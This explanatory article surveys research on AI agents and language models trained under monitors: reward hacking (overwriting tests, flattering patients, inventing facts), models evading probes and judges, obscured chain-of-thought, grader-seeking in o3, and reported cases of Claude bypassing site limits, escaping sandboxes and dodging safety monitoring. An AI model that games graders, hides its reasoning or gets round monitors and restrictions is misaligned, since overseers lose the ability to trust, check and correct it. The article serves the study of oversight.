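Positive rewards can also favor an early end if the agent gets to start again. In Road Runner, agents learned to die at the right moment on the first level so that they could repeat part of it, which earned more points than struggling with the second. Saunders and colleagues had trained their classifier to block such deaths. After 16 million frames, the agent found a new way to die by running along the top edge of the screen to the corner and waiting there for its pursuer, in a position the classifier did not recognize. The agent received a penalty only when it was blocked,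 so it received none for deaths the classifier missed. Deaths rose almost to the level of an agent without oversight, until the researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the training data and retrained the classifier.

Robotics researchers often prevent this incentive to end an episode early by keeping every reward from falling below zero. *SoloParkour* (2024), which uses the method of Chane-Sane and colleagues to teach a robot to cross obstacles, adds a bonus of 0.5 for every step the robot survives and raises any negative total to zero, so the robot never gains by ending an episode early. But survival bonuses can also distort behavior. In one experiment by Pardo and colleagues, the hopping robot learned to stay in place and collect its bonus for staying upright. A bonus of 0.5 per step also means that a robot stopped 100 steps early loses an additional 50 points, before discounting.

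## Language models trained under a monitor

Developers who train language models under a monitor usually let the model finish its answer before the monitor inspects it. If the monitor flags a problem, the training algorithm either subtracts a penalty from the reward or drops the answer from the training data, a practice researchers call screening. The flag corresponds to the trigger, and the penalty or dropped answer corresponds to the interruption. The model's choices affect how often it is flagged, so training can teach it to avoid flags.

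Language models trained under a monitor are only loosely comparable to agents that can be interrupted, because in most studies nothing stops the model midway. An agent that risks interruption can lose fewer steps by delaying the monitored behavior until the end of the episode. A model that is flagged only after it finishes its output gains nothing from this delay. It usually can't disable the monitor either, but it can still give up the behavior or continue it in a form that the monitor misses.

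### Three tasks with a loophole

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) tested penalties and screening on Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model. They built three training tasks, each with a loophole that lets the model score well without doing what the designer wanted. Exploiting such a loophole is usually called reward hacking, or cheating.

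| Task | What earns reward | Loophole |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Programming problems | 3 for passing the tests, 0.5 for code that compiles | Overwriting the tests |
| Patients' questions | 1 for agreeing with a physician's answer, 0.5 for agreeing with a patient who is wrong | Flattering the patient |
| Short biographies | Number of facts, share of true facts, overall quality | Inventing facts |

In this study, the model learned to use the loopholes through ordinary training with GRPO, whereas researchers in some earlier studies had prompted or fine-tuned the model to make it cheat. The training used groups of 16 answers to each question. Each setup had ten runs with different random seeds, which changed the order of the questions. Each run lasted 400 steps, or 200 for the biographies.

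The experiments used two kinds of monitor. A probe is a small classifier that takes the model's internal activity as input. A judge is a second language model, in most runs the much larger Qwen3 235B, that reads the answer and scores it from 0 to 10 for signs of cheating. The judge's instructions described the task and cheating in general but didn't mention the loophole, and the basic probe had been trained on data from other tasks. Qwen3-4B wrote no reasoning before its answers, so the judge could evaluate only the answers.

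Most of the analysis concerns the programming task, where a run counted as cheating if answers that used the loophole outnumbered correct ones, or if the share of correct answers had fallen below half its original level. Without a monitor, every run on the standard set of problems ended in cheating. Most runs still did when a flag from the probe or the judge led to a penalty.

The penalties didn't preserve much of the benefit of training either. With the judge, the model solved slightly more problems than before training, but far fewer than a model trained without the loophole. With the probe, it solved slightly fewer than before training.

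### When cheating pays

Wong and colleagues simulated monitors to separate how often a monitor is wrong from how predictable its errors are. They took correct verdicts on whether the model had cheated and reversed a random share of them, which left the monitors 90%, 70% or 50% accurate and gave the model no pattern of errors to learn. At 90% and 70% accuracy, the simulated monitors did as well as or better than real monitors that had been at least as accurate before training.

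For the 90% monitor, Wong and colleagues estimate that cheating earns 0.8 on average and trying to solve the problem earns about 1.25. Both figures follow from the task's rewards if a flag subtracts 3. An undetected cheat earns 3.5, so the average for cheating is

3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8

An honest attempt earns 0.5 if the code compiles and another 3 if it passes the tests, which happened about 35% of the time when cheating took hold. The monitor also wrongly flags one attempt in ten:

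0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25

More generally, let a be the monitor's accuracy, p the share of problems that the model can solve honestly, and w the penalty. Honest work then pays better when

a > 1/2 + 3(1 − p)/(2w)

The table gives this minimum accuracy for the three penalty sizes in the experiments. The model's initial success rate was 20% on the standard problems and 49% on an easier set.

| Problems solved honestly | Penalty of 1.5 | Penalty of 3 | Penalty of 6 |
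| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | Impossible | 90% | 70% |
| 35% | Impossible | 83% | 66% |
| 49% | Impossible | 76% | 63% |

A penalty of 1.5 does not deter cheating even if the monitor catches every cheat. A caught cheat still earns 2, while an honest attempt with a 35% success rate earns 1.55 on average. In the experiments, low penalties did not reduce cheating, and the model learned to use the loophole without first learning to evade the monitor.

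By the same calculation, a 70% accurate monitor with a penalty of 3 makes cheating worth 1.40 and honest work worth 0.65. Most runs under the real monitors also ended in cheating, so it is unsurprising that the 70% monitor matched them. The result for the 90% monitor is more informative. Under that monitor, cheating and honest work are both worth 0.8 at the starting success rate of 20%, and honest work becomes the better choice as soon as the model solves more problems than that.

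### Errors that a model can learn

A real monitor's accuracy can fall as the model adapts to it. If honest attempts are worth 1.25, cheating is the better choice once the monitor catches fewer than 75% of cheats. In three runs that Wong and colleagues examined, the judge's accuracy dropped by 43%. If a judge that initially caught 90% of cheats declined by the same fraction, it would catch about half, and a cheat would be worth almost 2.

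A model can evade a probe in two ways. In semantic evasion, the model writes cheats that the probe would have missed from the beginning. In representation evasion, the model's internal activity changes, so the probe gives the same text a lower score. To tell them apart, the researchers compared the probe's scores on the trained model's activity with its scores on the original model's. In every run with a probe penalty, semantic evasion came first, and representation evasion followed only after cheating had become dominant. Testing the model only at the end of training would not have revealed this order.

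Representation evasion is more worrying because it could also mislead other tools that inspect a model's internal activity, without any visible sign in its answers. But the shift doesn't prove that the model learned to fool the probe, since training on many cheats might change how the model represents cheating, so that a probe built to detect deception no longer responds to it.

One experiment suggests that a model can become harder to monitor even when it doesn't cheat. The researchers trained a new probe on cheats from three unmonitored runs. When they repeated those runs with the new probe, cheating never took hold and the model's internal activity didn't shift. In seven runs with new seeds, the probe also suppressed cheating, but its scores shifted down by 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.24 for the basic probe. An overseer who checked only the answers in those seven runs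 would have concluded that the probe worked and missed the damage to it.

Four judges performed about equally well on a fixed test set, but the more capable ones generally lost less accuracy when a model was trained against them. The trained model solved 19.4% of problems with GLM 5.1 as the judge and 12.7% with Qwen3 235B. Letting the judge reason before giving its verdict helped Qwen3 235B and hurt GLM 5.1.

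A second judge was also a poor check on the first. In the runs where the Qwen3 235B judge lost 43% of its accuracy, three other judges not used in the training lost between 30% and 34% on the same model's answers. The judges apparently share many weaknesses, so a developer who uses a new judge to check whether the old one has failed may get a much too favorable result.

### Penalizing or screening

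How strongly a monitor affects what the model learns depends partly on how the developer uses the monitor's score. Wong and colleagues compared a penalty proportional to the score, a fixed penalty for scores above a threshold, and screening. They also varied the penalty size and the flagging threshold. To compare the setups, they divided the average penalty early in training by the average of the other rewards. For example, if the penalty averages 0.3 and the other rewards average 1.2, the ratio is 0.25.

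At higher ratios, fewer runs ended in cheating (correlation −0.65). With probes, higher ratios were also associated with a larger internal shift, though more weakly (correlation of magnitude 0.24). A penalty large enough to deter cheating therefore also increases the incentive to evade the probe.

Proportional penalties probably encourage evasion most because they reward partial progress toward it. If the probe flags two cheats with scores of 0.9 and 0.6, a fixed penalty takes the same amount of reward from both, but a proportional one takes a third less from the second. Training therefore favors whatever lowered the score, even though the probe still caught the cheat. With a proportional penalty at the largest weight, 40% of runs degenerated and the model gave only wrong answers. It had learned to avoid the penalty by giving up the task, like the legged robot that wouldn't step onto the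 stairs.

Screening with a probe completely prevented the internal shift, presumably because a dropped answer doesn't update the model, so training doesn't reward lowering the score of an answer the probe would catch. This result is also some evidence that the penalty caused the shift in the other runs, since the model still trained on cheats when answers were screened.

But even with screening, the model went on cheating in ways that the probe had missed from the start. This is the bias that comes from deleting episodes. Deleting the cheats that the probe catches leaves only cheats that earned the full 3.5. Honest attempts with a 35% success rate average 1.55, so cheating looks more than twice as good as honest work. Screening with judges brought no benefit.

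### Easier problems and better monitors

Even without a monitor, only 60% of runs on the easier set of programming problems ended in cheating, compared with all runs on the standard set. Cheating also took hold about 70 steps later on average. Doubling the length of training hardly changed these results, so the easier problems seem to have done more than delay the models' discovery of how to cheat.

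An undetected cheat still earns more than an honest attempt on the easier set. The likely explanation is that GRPO can only reinforce what the model tries. A model that often succeeds honestly is rewarded for honest work many times before it finds the loophole.

Wong and colleagues then applied these lessons to the other two tasks. They lowered the threshold so that the monitors flagged more answers, replaced hard questions with easier ones, used a more capable judge, and switched from penalties to screening for the probes. The table compares cheating with its level in unmonitored training:

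| Task and monitor | Original penalty | Redesigned monitor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients' questions, probe | No reduction | −22.4 points |
| Patients' questions, judge | Some reduction | −23.2 points |
| Biographies, probe | No reduction | −9 points |
| Biographies, judge | No reduction | −86.2 points |

On the patients' questions, both redesigned monitors reduced cheating to the level of a model trained without the loophole. The probe lowered the model's performance by 1.2 points, while the judge didn't lower it. On the biographies, the judge completely stopped the model from inventing facts, but the probe made little difference. The probe had caught 68% of the cheats in its own training data but caught only about 30% of those that emerged while the model was learning. Screening and easier questions made the probe's results slightly worse.

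These reductions are strong evidence that the model gave up much of the cheating, because the researchers could identify cheats without the monitor. A developer who doesn't know the loophole would have only the number of flags as evidence. Wong and colleagues note that their loopholes were easier to identify than most real ones will be, and that larger models may evade monitors in more sophisticated ways. They conclude that better monitoring can't replace careful task design.

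### Penalties on written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor can read it. *Learning to Be Monitored* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) in which monitors detected cheating in programming tasks better when they could read the reasoning as well as the actions. But this advantage is fragile. According to Wong and colleagues' summary of the same experiment, penalizing a model for reasoning about cheating can fail to stop the cheating and lead the model to obscure its reasoning.

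Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a similar case, and Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main results. Google analyzed a small training run that didn't contribute to any released model to estimate what happens when training acts directly on a model's written reasoning.

During that run, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features that suggest cheating became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% at the end.

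If the model began with 100 shortcuts in a fixed number of tasks and shortcuts grew by the same 26%, unmentioned shortcuts would rise from about 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones would fall only from 89 to 80. Someone who tracked the vocabulary would think the problem had shrunk by more than half, although it had grown. A monitor that read the reasoning carefully could still have found most of the shortcuts, but the share it could find would have dropped from about 89% to 63%.

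Google also looked at a comparable run done after it had removed the reasoning from view. In that run, the model mentioned hacking about equally often throughout training. Direct pressure on the reasoning is therefore the most likely reason the model stopped mentioning hacking in the other run, though two small runs aren't enough to tell how large the effect would be elsewhere.

According to a report that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google avoids training directly against its monitors or using their output as a training signal. In practice, this is hard to guarantee. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that several configuration errors caused some of its training runs to use the model's reasoning by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports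 that 8% of training environments were affected, and suggests that checking 100 random inputs to the reward function would probably have revealed the mistake.

Training can also make reasoning more informative. Fu and colleagues gave models tasks with and without an added influence, such as a suggested answer or a reason to deceive, and trained the models to describe how the influence affected them. All three training methods they tried generally made monitors better at detecting the influence.

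Measuring this improvement is difficult because a model might have behaved the same way without the influence. Suppose a model gives a certain wrong answer in 50 of 100 cases with a misleading hint and in 20 of 100 without it. The hint is responsible for at least 30 of the 50. If the monitor flags 35 of the 50 as influenced by the hint, it may have found all 30, or it may have found only 15 and wrongly flagged the other 20. Its true detection rate therefore lies between 50% and 100%. On one task, a model's score improved by 12.45 points when based on the upper limit but worsened by 6.22 points when based on the lower one.

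The results still suggest that rewarding a model for openness affects its reasoning very differently from penalizing what it admits. But the models in this study stood to lose little reward by being open. A model that earns reward by cheating would lose that reward if it described the cheating to a monitor that penalizes it.

### Honest behavior or a satisfied grader

Whenever a grader rewards honest work, a model that has given up cheating behaves the same way as one that seeks only a good grade. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way to distinguish them. The researchers make two copies of a model and train each on invented documents about what its grader rewards and what its developers or users want. For example, in one copy's documents, the grader rewards finished tasks and the company's leadership values honesty.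 In the other's, the grader rewards honesty and the leadership values finished tasks. If the two copies then behave differently, each in the way its grader supposedly rewards, the original model was probably guided by its beliefs about the grader, which the researchers call reward-seeking.

They chose training over a simple statement in the prompt because a capable model might not believe the statement or might recognize it as a test. They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 from different points in a single training run, which aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model has promised a supervisor to be honest but can complete a programming task only by breaking the promise:

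| Version of o3 | Breaks the promise if the grader rewards completion | Breaks the promise if the grader rewards honesty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version is either the most or the least honest in the table, depending on what it believes about its grader. If the researchers had tested only the copy that believes its grader rewards honesty, the late version would have looked like the greatest improvement.

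Højmark and colleagues found the same trend in programming style, where nothing moral was at stake. Averaged over 14 evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader on matters such as which quotation marks to use, though the trend's strength varied between evaluations. When the conflict in the documents was between two other parties, the models' choices changed comparatively little over training. In a separate model trained to cheat, the difference between the two copies was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training.

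Reward-seeking is hard to remove by adding more training tasks. As long as the model correctly guesses what the grader wants, it gets as much reward as a model with the intended motives, so the reward provides no signal for changing its motives. The method for detecting reward-seeking can also fail. In some cases, models recognized the conflict between grader and users as a test and chose the side they thought the test would favor.

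Højmark and colleagues count a monitor in everyday use as a kind of grader, so their result is directly relevant to monitored agents. OpenAI likewise warns that if a model behaves well mainly because it believes it is being monitored, it will behave well only when it believes this. Such a model would be like an agent that takes the forbidden shortcut when the supervisor is away.

A visible grader can also make behavior worse. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* recounts that Anthropic deliberately trained a version of its Claude Opus model on tasks that invited cheating. The model then cheated on other graded tasks but still refused ordinary requests for help with serious crimes. It complied with those requests when the prompt said it would be graded and the surroundings contained an obvious grader. The model's behavior therefore depends as much on what it believes the grader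 rewards as on whether it believes a grader is present.

### Stops in the middle of a task

No published experiment appears to have trained language-model agents with behavior-triggered stops mid-task and measured what they learned. The closest known case is a classifier that Anthropic described in August 2026, after its models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security tests. When the classifier detects an attempt to probe or escape a test environment, it blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person.

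Anthropic then built a similar classifier for some of its riskier reinforcement learning environments, modified so that models would have no incentive to evade the monitoring. At least one major developer therefore takes learned avoidance seriously when designing training, but the announcement includes no measurements of how the change affected the models.

Agents can also adapt to stops without any training. Help Net Security's *AI agents shrugged off stop warnings and grabbed restricted data* (2026) describes tests in which a tripwire ended a run. In these tests, all four models could use a log of earlier stops to get past the tripwire in later runs.

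Studies that look only at finished answers can't show whether a language model trained under such stops would delay a forbidden act until it had secured its other rewards, or try to disable the monitor. Both behaviors require an agent that takes many steps and has some access to its surroundings, as coding agents do.

### Workarounds on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes what the company's models did on the live internet during tests and internal use. It covers cases in which Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, reached data that required a token or a fee, and got around a limit in one of its own tools. Anthropic judged the practical impact of the known cases to be minimal.

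According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, Anthropic describes most of this behavior as persistence. When Claude couldn't finish a task as given, it worked around the restriction instead of stopping. This resembles learned avoidance, since a model that often lost reward when it was stopped might well learn to keep going. But the report doesn't show that interruptions taught Claude to work around restrictions.

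Most of the restrictions were obstacles to the task, such as a practice form that failed to load or a tool that returned an error. An agent that had never been interrupted would have the same reason to get past them, because finishing the task brings reward and giving up usually doesn't. Some cases look like mistakes. One model, told to stop before the last step, submitted a form several times because it expected another confirmation page.

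Anthropic has also identified a more direct cause, which is that some training environments rewarded models for working around tool restrictions. The company is removing or repairing these environments, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*. Such environments reward the workaround itself, whether or not anyone ever stops the agent.

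The Opus model that Anthropic trained to cheat offers some experimental support for this explanation. Its training used 80 real environments where cheating was possible. In later simulations, it broke out of its sandbox and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring in order to cheat. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved as much. Rewarding a model for cheating can therefore lead it to resist monitoring even if it has never been stopped, although this model had far more exposure to flawed environments than a normal one.

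Anthropic cautions that a model's own explanations aren't a reliable guide to its motives, according to the Russian technology site iXBT (*Anthropic рассказала как ИИ-агент отправлял ложные доносы в полицию*, 2026). Asking Claude why it acted as it did therefore wouldn't show whether stops contributed. To find out, researchers would have to train two copies of a model on the same tasks, stop only one of them when it breaks a rule, and compare how often each copy works around a restriction that neither has encountered before.
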